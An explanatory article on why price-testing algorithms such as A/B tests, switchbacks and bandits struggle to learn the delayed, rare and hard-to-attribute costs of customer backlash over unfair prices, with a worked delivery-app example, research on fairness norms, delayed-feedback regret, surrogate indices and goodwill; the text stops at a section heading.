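# Why price-testing algorithms struggle to learn the cost of customer backlash

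## Price experiments, fairness norms and the cost of backlash

Algorithmic pricing is the use of computer programs to set prices automatically. Airlines have priced seats this way for decades, and online shops, ride-hailing companies and landlords have adopted it since about 2010. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, surveyed pricing managers, most of them at large companies. About two thirds of the 71 who gave usable answers worked for firms that used a pricing algorithm for at least some products.

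A price-testing algorithm rarely starts with a reliable estimate of how demand responds to price. It builds one through price experiments, in which it varies prices across customers, products or periods and records what sells. Sales respond at once, so the estimate improves quickly. But customers also hold widely shared beliefs about which price rises are acceptable, and a seller that violates them can lose those customers months later or attract bad press. An algorithm that learns only from sales has trouble learning the cost of this backlash.

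### How a pricing algorithm experiments

The simplest price experiment is the A/B test. The seller randomly assigns customers or products to two groups, sets the usual price for one group and a test price for the other during the same weeks, and compares the results. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the price.

Splitting customers is the obvious way to do this, and many sellers avoid it. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, warn that charging shoppers different prices for the same thing could constitute price discrimination, with legal and ethical concerns attached. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who worked at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, flatly call it illegal.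 Amazon splits its products instead. Cooprider and Nassiri (2023), in *Science of price experimentation at Amazon*, describe tests in which some products follow a new pricing policy and others the old one, while all shoppers see the same price for any given product. (The grocery-delivery company Instacart did run tests that showed different shoppers different prices.)

A switchback experiment alternates prices over time. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which a retailer randomly picks either the usual price or a small discount for each period, charges it to everybody, and compares demand across periods. This makes the estimate more precise because each product is compared with itself. At Amazon, reassigning each product every day to the old or the new policy can reduce the standard error, the usual measure of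 how much an estimate varies by chance, by about 60%.

When an experiment switches back and forth between prices, an earlier price can still affect today's sales, a problem known as carry-over. In ride-hailing, drivers' locations may still reflect an earlier pricing rule, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out. On Amazon, a low price on Monday can bring a product more traffic from search and recommendations, and so more sales on Tuesday. Amazon deals with this by using a crossover design, in which half the products follow the new policy for three weeks and then swap with the other half for three more. Analysts discard the first week of each phase so that the carry-over can die down, as Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* explains. A week may well be long enough for search rankings to adjust, but it may not be long enough for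 customers' resentment to fade. Either way, the method discards the after-effects of a price without counting them as part of its cost.

Customers can also distort a switchback experiment by waiting for a discount they expect soon, which depresses sales at the usual price and makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this error. Wu and colleagues calculate that if buyers value a purchase half as much when it comes one period later, and the discount appears in half of all periods, the standard two-price comparison overstates price sensitivity by 50%, even when the seller can tell which buyers waited.

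A/B tests and switchbacks produce an estimate, which someone then uses to set prices. A bandit algorithm combines estimation and price setting. It repeatedly picks a price, records the reward, and shifts towards the prices that do better. One popular version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible earnings for every price, draws one value at random from each range, and charges the price with the highest draw. A price with little data behind it has a wide range, so the algorithm tries it fairly often. As sales come in, the ranges narrow and the algorithm stops choosing the poor prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a field test of Thompson sampling on roughly 5,000 items at Walmart.com. Over five weeks, it raised revenue per item by a statistically significant amount compared with the shop's existing pricing.

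Trying a price in order to learn about it, at the risk of a worse result now, is exploration. Regret is the total reward lost by learning, compared with choosing the best option from the start. Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, write it out for a seller who faces T customers in turn. Let D(p) be the probability that a customer buys at price p. The expected revenue from that customer is

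R(p) = p × D(p),

and some price p* makes this as large as possible. Regret is T × R(p*) minus the revenue the seller can expect to collect while learning. Dai and colleagues suggest reading it as the sum a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance, for instance through market research. When the seller posts one price at a time and assumes nothing about the shape of demand, even the best algorithm has worst-case regret that grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. The survey turns such rates into customers, with all constants set to one. Out of 10,000 customers, a seller learning at that rate forgoes the revenue of about 464. If regret grows only as the square root of T, which is possible when the seller already knows the general form of the demand curve, the figure is about 100.

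These good results are why people trust bandit algorithms to set prices, but they all concern only the reward in the formula.

### What the algorithm maximises

For a seller that knows its costs, the usual reward is margin per period, which is the number of units sold times the difference between price and unit cost. Researchers often leave out cost and use revenue. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026), the seller earns the posted price each round if the customer buys and nothing otherwise. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) studies tests that measure how price affects quantity demanded and profit. At Alibaba, Liu and colleagues set a new price each day and based their reward on revenue or profit per visitor to the product page. None of these quantities includes a term for fairness.

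The formulation that Dai and colleagues call "now-standard" goes further by having a new customer arrive in every round. No customer returns, so none can remember a price or stay away because of one. This simplification is reasonable for working out how fast a seller can learn a demand curve, but it excludes backlash by assumption.

Some pricing programs consider future revenue as well as the immediate sale. During a 30-day test on luxury goods, Alibaba's program at one point priced products below cost, then earned more over the remaining days of the sale. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (2026) models this kind of planning with an ideal seller who chooses the price p that maximises (p + b) × D(p), where b, the "purchase shadow", is the difference a purchase makes to expected future revenue. But in that model the future depends only on whether the customer bought, not on the price paid.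 Expected future revenue is therefore the same whether a customer resents paying $10.50 or happily pays $10. To account for that resentment, a program that plans ahead also needs data that reflect it.

In practice, managers add fairness rules to pricing algorithms by hand. Spann and colleagues followed a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums and that let software set its shelf prices. The managers limited overnight price changes, maximum prices and the gap between comparable products, so that a plush raccoon at $10 would not sit beside a plush penguin at $90. Alibaba's team settled on one price change a day, partly because they feared that faster changes would damage a product's "price image". Such limits are sensible, but they are managers' guesses about what customers will tolerate, and an algorithm that maximises margin within them cannot learn whether the guesses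 are right.

### What customers think is fair

A fairness norm is a widely shared belief about which price rises or price differences are acceptable. The classic evidence comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. In 1984 and 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver, read them short stories about invented firms, and asked whether each firm had acted fairly. When two stories differed in one detail, interviewers read each to a separate group so that nobody could compare them.

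In their best-known question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82% called the increase unfair or very unfair.

In textbook economics, there is nothing wrong with raising the price when demand rises. Kahneman and colleagues explain the objection to it by a principle they named dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the terms of a "reference transaction", usually the price they have come to expect (their reference price, which shifts with the prices they meet). The firm is entitled to its usual profit. It may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to increase it at the expense of the customers' reference price. When the store raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $20 after the snowstorm, it gains $5 at the customer's expense. Had the wholesale price risen by $5, the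 customer would have paid the same $20, but the store would have gained nothing.

Two of the grocery questions describe a shortage and a price increase, but the grocer's costs rise in only one of them. In that one, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce, and a grocer who pays 30 cents more per head raises his price by 30 cents. In the other, Red Delicious apples are in short supply, and a grocer who receives a shipment at the regular wholesale cost charges 25% more than usual. Respondents accepted the lettuce increase by 79% to 21% and condemned the apple increase by 63% to 37%.

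| What the firm did | Judged unfair |
|---|---|
| Passed a 30-cent rise in wholesale cost on to lettuce buyers | 21% |
| Kept table prices unchanged after its own costs fell by $20 | 47% |
| Raised apple prices 25% in a shortage, with wholesale cost unchanged | 63% |
| Charged 5% more in the one town where it had no competitor | 76% |
| Repriced peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rose | 79% |
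| Raised shovel prices from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Raised a tenant's rent on learning that he now worked nearby and would hardly move | 91% |

Several of these answers are a problem for pricing algorithms. The 91% objected to a landlord who used what he had learned about one particular person, and personalised pricing does the same. In the peanut butter question, people objected to repricing goods already in stock as soon as the cost of replacing them changes, which software makes easy. And when Kahneman and colleagues asked other people about the grocery chain with a mark-up of 10% or 15% instead of 5%, the answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that keeping price increases small, the natural way to limit the risk of an experiment, does little to make them seem fairer, although customers who think a price is unfair may not stop buying.

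Customers seem to object less when a test removes a discount than when it raises the price above list. When a car dealer facing a shortage began charging $200 above list price, 71% of respondents called it unfair. When a dealer who had been selling at $200 below list went back to the list price, 42% called it unfair. The customer pays $200 more either way, but taking back a discount looks more like the end of a favour than a loss. A retailer that keeps a high list price and tests only discounts, like the one in Wu and colleagues' model, therefore runs less risk of backlash, though the risk is far from zero.

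An upward price test almost inevitably violates the fairness norm, because the experimenter tries to isolate the effect of price by keeping everything else constant, including costs. Customers in the test therefore pay more while the seller's costs stay the same, as in the snow-shovel story. Spann and colleagues observe that ordinary demand-based pricing has the same weakness, because its prices often rise for reasons unrelated to cost.

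These findings come from surveys in two Canadian cities some forty years ago, in which people judged hypothetical shops. Kahneman and colleagues thought the general conclusion would hold elsewhere, but they expected the detailed rules to vary and norms to change over time. People judge fairness against a reference price because it is normal, whether or not it was ever just, and an unfair practice that spreads slowly enough may become the new norm. Air travellers, for example, now put up with price swings that bus passengers would not. A seller that builds the 1986 paper's rules into its software would therefore need to adapt them to its own market and update them as norms change.

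### What backlash costs

Backlash cost is everything a seller loses because customers or the public judge its pricing unfair. It excludes ordinary lost sales, such as when someone decides that dinner is not worth $10.50 that evening. That customer does not resent the seller and may well order next week, and an algorithm can detect the missing order in the sales figures.

Much of the backlash cost probably comes from customers who stop buying without telling anyone. In the Canadian survey, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily shut. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so on the telephone, so the figure measures indignation better than it predicts churn, the share of customers who stop buying in a given period. Other customers complain, ask for refunds, write bad reviews and take up staff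 time. Occasionally complaints prompt more complaints and grow into a firestorm, a sudden burst of public anger, mostly on social media. The fast-food chain Wendy's faced this kind of controversy in 2024 over its plans for dynamic pricing. Backlash can also lead to lawsuits, fines and new rules. Kahneman and colleagues noted that a sense of unfairness can have large effects once it influences legislation or regulation.

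Spann and colleagues interviewed five senior pricing experts. One of them, Kevin Bright, formerly head of pricing in Europe at the consultancy McKinsey, said that reputational risk was "top of mind" for managers. Another, Mark Billige of the consultancy Simon-Kucher, had noticed that customers complain that a price is "more than someone else or more than it was yesterday", and seldom that it is simply too high. An A/B test across customers creates the first grievance, and a switchback creates the second.

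The cost of backlash is hard for an algorithm to learn because it is delayed, rare, lumpy and difficult to attribute. These properties often occur together, but they are different problems.

*Delayed* means the loss comes well after the price that caused it. For example, a ski hotel raises its Christmas rates and fills every room, but the guests who felt cheated book elsewhere in spring. Kahneman and colleagues quote a version of this from the trade: "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March."

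Backlash is rare in the sense that the same action usually doesn't cause it. For example, a florist might double the price of roses every Valentine's Day for nineteen years without any backlash, and then in the twentieth year a local paper reports the increase. The florist could learn very little from the first nineteen years about how bad the twentieth would be.

A loss is *lumpy* when it arrives in one large piece. For example, a caterer might raise its prices to a corporate client slightly every quarter and see no drop in orders until the client cancels the whole contract. Cancelled contracts are fairly common in catering, but the earlier price increases caused no small losses from which the caterer could have estimated the large one.

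*Hard to attribute* means nothing in the data connects the loss to a particular decision. If a supermarket changes 400 prices in a month and a regular customer stops coming, she may have left because of the price of coffee or nappies, or she may have moved house.

### A running example

A delivery app shows what these properties do to the arithmetic. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real company.

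The app has 100,000 customers, each of whom orders one meal a week. A meal costs the app $8 to supply and sells for $10, so the weekly margin is 100,000 × $2 = $200,000. The pricing algorithm then charges everyone $10.50 for four weeks. Orders fall by 5%, to 95,000, but each earns a margin of $2.50, so the weekly margin rises by $37,500 to $237,500. The test price is better on this measure, which the algorithm maximises, and the gain appears in the sales data almost immediately.

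The test results don't show two costs. First, some weeks after the test ends, 1% of the exposed customers, or 1,000 people, leave on top of the usual churn. Each is worth $200 to the app, which is 100 weeks of orders at the old margin. Second, each week at the higher price carries a 0.5% chance of a scandal that costs $10 million.

| | Per week at $10.50 | Four-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin, recorded at once | +$37,500 | +$150,000 |
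| Later departures: 1,000 customers at $200 | nothing yet | −$200,000 |
| Scandal: 0.5% weekly chance of losing $10 million | −$50,000 on average | −$200,000 on average |
| Total | | −$250,000 on average |

Either hidden cost alone is enough to turn the gain into a loss, but neither is likely to show up during the test. The departures come later, and about 98% of four-week tests would end without a scandal (0.995⁴ ≈ 0.98). A bandit algorithm using recorded margin would count $37,500 of regret for every week at $10. With the hidden costs included, the regret would instead come from the weeks at $10.50, averaging $62,500 each.

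## Delay: losses that appear after a price test has ended

The delivery app's four-week test earns an extra $1.50 per customer, but later departures cost $2 per customer. Even without a scandal, the test therefore loses 50 cents per customer, though only the gain is visible when the test ends.

Researchers call this problem delayed feedback, meaning that the learner sees the result of a choice some time after making it. In the standard model, an algorithm picks an option in each round and has to keep choosing while it waits for earlier results. Each result arrives some rounds later, labeled with the round it belongs to. The problem is harder when results arrive without labels.

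### What a bandit does while it waits

A pricing algorithm must show a price to every customer who opens the app, so it cannot wait for delayed losses to appear before choosing one. All the early evidence favours the higher price. Suppose the algorithm begins by charging 1,000 customers $10 and another 1,000 customers $10.50. After one week, it has recorded an average margin of $2 per customer at the old price and about $2.38 at the new one. The difference is more than twenty times its standard error, so a bandit algorithm such as Thompson sampling would then charge $10.50 almost every time. If customers start leaving twelve weeks after they first see the higher price, nearly all the app's customers will have been paying it for eleven weeks when the first departures occur.

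Most theory of delayed feedback assumes that the algorithm's records show which outcomes have not yet arrived. But when a customer buys, the app records the margin at once, and nothing in its data marks the customer's later reaction as missing. The theory therefore helps only a seller that has defined the reward to include later departures, because an algorithm rewarded on margin alone never receives feedback about them, however long it runs.

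### How much delay adds to regret

Let T be the number of rounds and K the number of options. Let Δᵢ be the gap between option i and the best option, meaning how much worse it does per round on average. Without delay, a good algorithm's regret grows roughly as

Σ log(T) / Δᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the inferior options. The logarithm grows very slowly, so most of the regret comes early.

In 2013, Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári showed that delay adds a term to this regret rather than multiplying it. If delays are random and unrelated to the outcomes, the added term is at most about K × E[d], where E[d] is the average delay in rounds. If delays can follow any pattern, it is at most about K × σ_max, where σ_max is the largest number of outcomes missing at once. Neither term contains T, so the added regret stays bounded as T grows, as long as the backlog of missing outcomes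 does not grow.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) later removed the factor K from the penalty for arbitrary delays, reducing it to about σ_max × Δ_avg, where Δ_avg is the average gap across the options. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

To put this penalty in dollars for the delivery app, suppose that every four weeks at $10.50 drive away another 1% of customers, and that each customer leaves twelve weeks after the price that drove them away. Spread evenly, the departures cost 50 cents per customer per week, while the recorded gain is 37.5 cents. So $10.50 is worse than $10 by 12.5 cents, and the average gap across the two prices is 6.25 cents. With 100,000 customers and a twelve-week wait, 1.2 million outcomes are missing at a time. Multiplying that by 6.25 cents gives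 a penalty of $75,000, which is what the app would lose by splitting its customers evenly between the prices for twelve weeks while it waited. A bandit that counts only margin would lose $12,500 a week for as long as it kept the higher price.

These results assume a short list of options, while a price can take any value in a range. Liu, Chen and Huang (2026) cover this case in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, assuming that similar prices bring similar rewards. They find that delay adds about √D to the regret, where D is the sum of all the delays. For a single price, the regret from learning itself grows at worst as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of customers, as it does without delay. If the average delay stays the same, D grows in proportion to T, so √D grows more slowly than the regret from learning and becomes the smaller of the two over a long enough run.

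### When bad news comes later than good

In pricing, unlike in the cases discussed so far, the delay usually depends on the outcome, because a purchase registers in seconds and a customer's departure takes months. When it does, the early results are a biased sample, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) analyse this case for linear bandits in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*. In a linear bandit, each option has n features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them, so trying one option also teaches the algorithm about others. A seller might describe each offer by its price, the time of day and the delivery distance.

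Their algorithm selects in advance which choices it will use for estimation, then keeps playing until almost all of those outcomes have arrived. It calculates each option's loss twice, filling in the few missing outcomes first with the most favourable values and then with the least favourable. It discards an option only if that option does clearly worse than another even when the missing outcomes are filled in its favour. This prevents it from dropping a good option, or favouring a bad one, just because some results arrived faster.

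This caution adds regret of about √n times the longest average delay of any option, so with 16 features the penalty is four times what it would be if delay and outcome were unrelated. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a set of options whose quick feedback looks the same for every option except the best one. The inferior options differ only in their slow outcomes, so unless the algorithm happens to try the best option, it learns nothing useful until those outcomes arrive.

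| How the delay behaves | Added regret when each option is learned separately | Added regret in a linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to the outcome | Longest average delay of any option | The same |
| Arbitrary, unrelated to the outcome | Largest number of missing outcomes | The same |
| Random, related to the outcome | Longest average delay of any option | √n × longest average delay of any option |
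| Exactly proportional to the loss | Average delay of the best option | Maximum possible delay |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

When delay is exactly proportional to loss and the algorithm learns about each option separately, an option with a lot of missing feedback must be a bad one, so the algorithm can drop it without waiting. The delivery app cannot do this because, in week four, a customer who will leave in week twelve orders dinner just like a customer who will stay.

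When the app's test ends, the recorded gain is $1.50 per customer, but each customer whose decision is still unknown might leave, at a cost of $200. If all of them leave, they cancel the gain even if they make up only 0.75% of customers. Ruling out a loss would therefore require knowing what at least 99.25% of customers had decided.

### How often early results point the wrong way

A delayed loss matters most when it reverses the conclusion of a test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem. Their platforms typically run tests for three days to three months. Most participants thought that the early and late effects of a change rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for instance, researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision after two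 weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them.

However, the participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players give up; pricing tests on goods that customers book in advance; and changes to the quality of content. The reassuring figures also have limits. Two months is a short time for resentful customers to leave, and platforms tend to stop tests with bad early results, so their long-running tests are not a representative sample.

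Ads on a free service are comparable to a price, because users give up attention to use it. In a long experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Facebook switched off some of its feed's quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active after two years.

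The best-documented reversal in pricing comes from Airbnb and does not involve customer resentment. *The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) describes tests of the prices that Airbnb recommends to its hosts. In the paper's illustration, the usual algorithm offers a night in May at $100 and sells three bookings within the test period, for $300. The new algorithm starts at $150 and sells one, so it appears to have cut revenue by half. It then lowers its price as the date approaches and sells three more at $100. The early result was wrong because the test ended before all the bookings were made, and the new algorithm finished with $450 against $400, a gain of 12.5%.

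*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) says that raising prices probably increases revenue at first and reduces it later as users leave. The paper gives this as an example of a delayed loss but does not measure it. There is little public evidence that resentment over prices reverses test results, though a 28-month experiment at a catalogue retailer is a notable exception.

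### How many customers it takes to see the departures

The missing losses are not too small to find. Suppose that 10% of the app's customers would have left by some later date anyway, and that the price test raises this to 11%. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of customers needed in each group:

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average churn rate and d is the difference to be found. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.105 and d = 0.01, the answer is about 15,000 customers per group. The app has 100,000, so it could run this test with fewer than a third of them.

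The app would also lose much less money that way. If 15,000 customers see the higher price for four weeks, the app earns an extra $22,500, then loses 150 customers worth $30,000. The net loss is $7,500, compared with $50,000 when everybody sees the higher price.

Smaller effects are harder to detect. The test breaks even when departures rise by 0.75 percentage points, and detecting that rise takes about 26,000 customers per group, or just over half of the app's customers. Detecting a half-point rise would take about 59,000 per group, more than the app has. But a rise that small would cost only $1 per customer, so the test would still make money.

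This calculation requires two groups of customers, each kept at one price, and a bandit doesn't maintain such groups. If it leaves only 1,000 customers at $10, the standard error of the difference in churn is almost one percentage point, about as large as the effect. Customers the algorithm has moved back and forth between prices don't clearly belong to either group.

Switchback experiments and Amazon's product splits leave no group of customers who saw only the old prices. To measure departures, a seller has to split its customers between old and new prices, which many avoid. It could give different towns different prices, but it would then have far fewer independent units to compare.

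### Predicting departures from early signs

A seller may not be willing to delay a decision long enough to see how many customers leave. The main alternative is to use proxy outcomes, which are early measurements that help predict a later outcome. Doctors similarly judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, before they know whether patients live longer.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several proxies into one prediction of the long-run outcome. The method needs experimental data that record who received the treatment and the proxies' values soon afterwards. It also needs older data on people who were not in an experiment, with the same proxies and the long-run outcome.

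The delivery app would start with its old records. For customers whom it has followed for a year, it fits a model that predicts how much they were eventually worth from what they did in their first few weeks: how often they ordered, how often they opened the app without ordering, whether they complained. This prediction is the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the long-run outcome, S stands for the proxies and X for what the app knew about the customer beforehand. The app then calculates the index for every customer in the price test. The difference between the average index at $10.50 and the average at $10 is its estimate of the long-run effect.

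The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned as good as randomly, which a proper experiment ensures. The link between the proxies and the long-run outcome must be the same in the old data as in the experiment. Finally, the treatment must affect the long-run outcome only through the proxies, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. For the app, surrogacy means that if you already know how often a customer ordered and whether she complained, also knowing which price she saw doesn't help you predict whether she will stay.

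This assumption fails when customers feel resentment they have not yet expressed. Suppose two customers each ordered four meals during the test and never complained. One paid $10 a meal. The other paid $10.50, noticed, and will try a rival app in the autumn. Their proxies are identical, so the index makes the same prediction for both.

Suppose complaints are the app's only proxy for departures. In the old records, customers who complained were 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The price test raises the share of customers who complain by one percentage point, so the index predicts that departures will rise by 0.2 percentage points, at a cost of 40 cents per customer. Subtracting this from the recorded gain of $1.50 gives an estimated net gain of $1.10 per customer. The app actually loses 50 cents per customer, because most of the people who leave never complained.

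Athey and colleagues derive a formula for this error. It takes the difference in long-run outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same proxies, and weights it by how poorly the proxies predict who was treated. In the app, complaints predict this very poorly, so nearly all of the missing $1.60 ends up as error. A seller who assumes a maximum size for the hidden effect can calculate a range for the true result. For the app, a hidden cost above $1.10 per customer, or an extra 0.55% of customers leaving, would reverse the decision.

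Researchers cannot check whether surrogacy holds using only the experiment's early data and the old records. They also need long-run outcomes from people who took part in an experiment, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Adding proxies makes the assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who judges ads by clicks. In the old data, clicks were correlated with purchases because the ads were informative. A clickbait ad gets clicks but sells nothing, and adding time spent on the website as a proxy would help to detect it. For the delivery app, an equivalent proxy would be signs that a customer is looking at competitors, but those signs mostly appear in the competitors' data.

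Old data can also be misleading about the proxies. Having little time to cook makes people order often and also makes them unlikely to leave, so frequent orders predict loyalty without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden factors lead to overestimates of long-run effects, and that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls.

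The length of the early period mattered a great deal when researchers could check the index against actual long-term results. Athey and colleagues used a job-training programme in Riverside, California, whose participants other researchers had followed for nine years. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure early.

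| Quarters of early data | Employment effect so far | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, extending the early effect into the future would have given almost twice the true figure. The index came close to the true figure, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the nine-year measurement. With only one to three quarters of data, the index was far too low, and a direct check showed that surrogacy failed over those shorter periods. Six quarters is much shorter than nine years, but it still means waiting a year and a half.

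### A test with newspaper subscribers

The closest trial of this method in pricing comes from *The Boston Globe*. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) examines which digital subscribers the newspaper should offer a discount in order to earn the most from them over three years.

Their first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper cut the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks and told them by email. It chose them at random, but gave a higher chance of selection to subscribers with a high predicted risk of cancelling. As proxies for three-year revenue, Yang and colleagues used six months of revenue from each subscriber and the number of articles each one read in the website's 20 most visited sections. They used older records to link these proxies to three-year revenue.

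The resulting rule would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. The index predicted that this would raise revenue by $40 per subscriber over three years, compared with offering no discounts (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). A second experiment in 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, produced a rule with a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber. Together the two rules were worth an estimated $4 million to $5 million over three years.

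After 18 months, the researchers derived a new rule from actual revenue and compared it with the rule that the index of six-month proxies would have given. The proxy rule earned $8 less per subscriber, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of $24 to a gain of $5, so the difference could easily be chance. The two rules matched for 72% of subscribers. A rule based on early revenue alone, without the index, did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount.

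The index failed when it used only one month of proxies. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the first month's data could not show how subscribers would react when the full price returned. Proxies for backlash likewise help only if they cover the period when customers react.

The study is encouraging but does not settle the matter for price rises. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, the comparison with 18-month revenue had little statistical power and could have missed a loss of $20 per subscriber. The offers were also discounts or small gifts, which customers have little reason to resent until they end. A newspaper can also see when a subscriber cancels, while a delivery app has to guess whether a customer who has stopped ordering is angry or on holiday.

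Yang and colleagues also point out, in the method's favour, that a seller choosing between two prices needs to know only which is better, not by exactly how much. An index with a large error can still lead to the right choice if it gets the sign of the difference right. In the delivery app's case, hidden resentment changes that sign, so the index leads to the wrong choice.

### Holdout groups

Companies must sometimes wait for the real outcome, if only to check the proxies. They usually do this with a holdout group, a random set of customers who stay on the old policy for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Sigerson and colleagues found at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single change for three months or longer. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and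 that even a few are very valuable.

A holdout also deals with a limitation of the ordinary surrogate index. The index predicts the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as an eight-week discount, so it leaves out the effects that a permanent price rise continues to have after the early data stop. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a version that projects the proxies forward period by period. In two experiments on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users, this version reduced the error by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. At Airbnb, Le and Deng rejected the surrogate index for pricing because prices there interact with the market in too many ways for any set of proxies to capture.

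Dmitriev and colleagues list several problems with long experiments. One is survivorship bias. If the app compares only customers who are still active after six months, it leaves out those whom the higher price drove away, and the remaining ones look content. The app can avoid this by counting everyone it originally assigned to each price, including those who have left. Another problem is that websites often recognise visitors by cookies, small files that people delete. A returning visitor without a cookie looks like a new customer and may be assigned to the other price. An app with user accounts largely avoids this.

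The way companies run tests causes other difficulties. A pricing algorithm keeps learning during the experiment, so after six months the company is comparing the holdout with a series of policies rather than the one it set out to test. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users, since a customer who orders twice a year may not open the app during the test. And keeping a holdout at the old price means that some customers pay more than others for months, which is itself a common grievance. The newspaper reduced this risk by charging most people its normal price and giving a few others a discount.

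Delayed departures can still be measured despite these problems. The delivery app needs about 30,000 customers in two fixed groups and a record of who leaves, and it must keep both groups in place until the departures have happened. Delay alone slows the app's learning but does not prevent it, provided that the loss eventually appears in the records of the customers who saw the higher price.

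## Goodwill: a customer state that sales figures do not show

Some customers who resent a price stay but order less often, or start comparing prices and react badly to the next increase. They have lost some of their goodwill, a willingness to keep buying that builds up over time and does not appear in sales records.

### How damage builds up and fades

A simple way to model goodwill is to let high prices damage it and let time repair it. Let d be the damage in a given week, p the price and r the reference price. Then

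damage next week = ρ × d + γ × max(p − r, 0).

The persistence factor ρ is the share of this week's damage that remains next week. The charge γ is the new damage done by each dollar above the reference price, so a price at or below the reference adds no damage.

If ρ is 0.95, damage fades by 5% a week and halves in ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 weeks, more than three times the length of the delivery app's test.

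*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) uses an equation of this kind for trade between a seller's software and a buyer's. An offer above the buyer's limit adds to the damage even if the buyer rejects it, but only if the buyer can tell which seller made it. In a companion paper, *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (Xie, 2026), the damage works like a hidden surcharge, so the seller must charge less for the buyer to accept. High prices also slow the seller's learning, because a product that nobody buys produces no evidence of how well it suits people. Both papers work out what would follow if goodwill behaved this way, but neither measures ρ or γ in a real market.

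Suppose the delivery app's customers still regard $10 as the normal price, and none of them leave. Each week at $10.50 adds one point of damage, and each point reduces orders by 1%. Under the equation, the damage reaches 3.7 points by the end of the four-week test. Orders lost during the test reduce the app's recorded gain from $150,000 to about $136,000. The price then returns to $10, but orders stay below normal for months, which costs another $148,000. About 93% of the orders lost to resentment are lost after the test ends.

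### How a bandit records the damage

A standard bandit treats sales at a price as the result of that price alone. Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Price with Reference Effects*, call this assumption memoryless demand. The assumption fails as soon as the app's test of $10.50 ends. In the first week back at $10, the app takes about 96,300 orders instead of 100,000 and earns $192,600 instead of $200,000. The $10.50 price caused this loss, but the bandit attributes it to $10 and lowers its estimate for that price. The higher price then looks even better than it did during the test.

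Staying at $10.50 would correct the estimate only slowly. Under the same assumptions, the weekly margin at $10.50 would remain above the old $200,000 for about seven months before the accumulated damage pulled it lower. If a bandit averages all its past results for a price, that average would take about 94 weeks to fall below $200,000.

Customers' memory of past prices can also bias an estimate the other way. If sales jump when a price falls from $10.50 to $10, customers may be responding to the $10 price itself or to the drop from what they paid last week. Kazerouni and Van Roy point out that choosing each period's price independently may not be enough to separate these explanations. The seller may have to plan sequences of prices, for example holding $10 long enough for customers to get used to it.

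### A boycott that lasted 28 months

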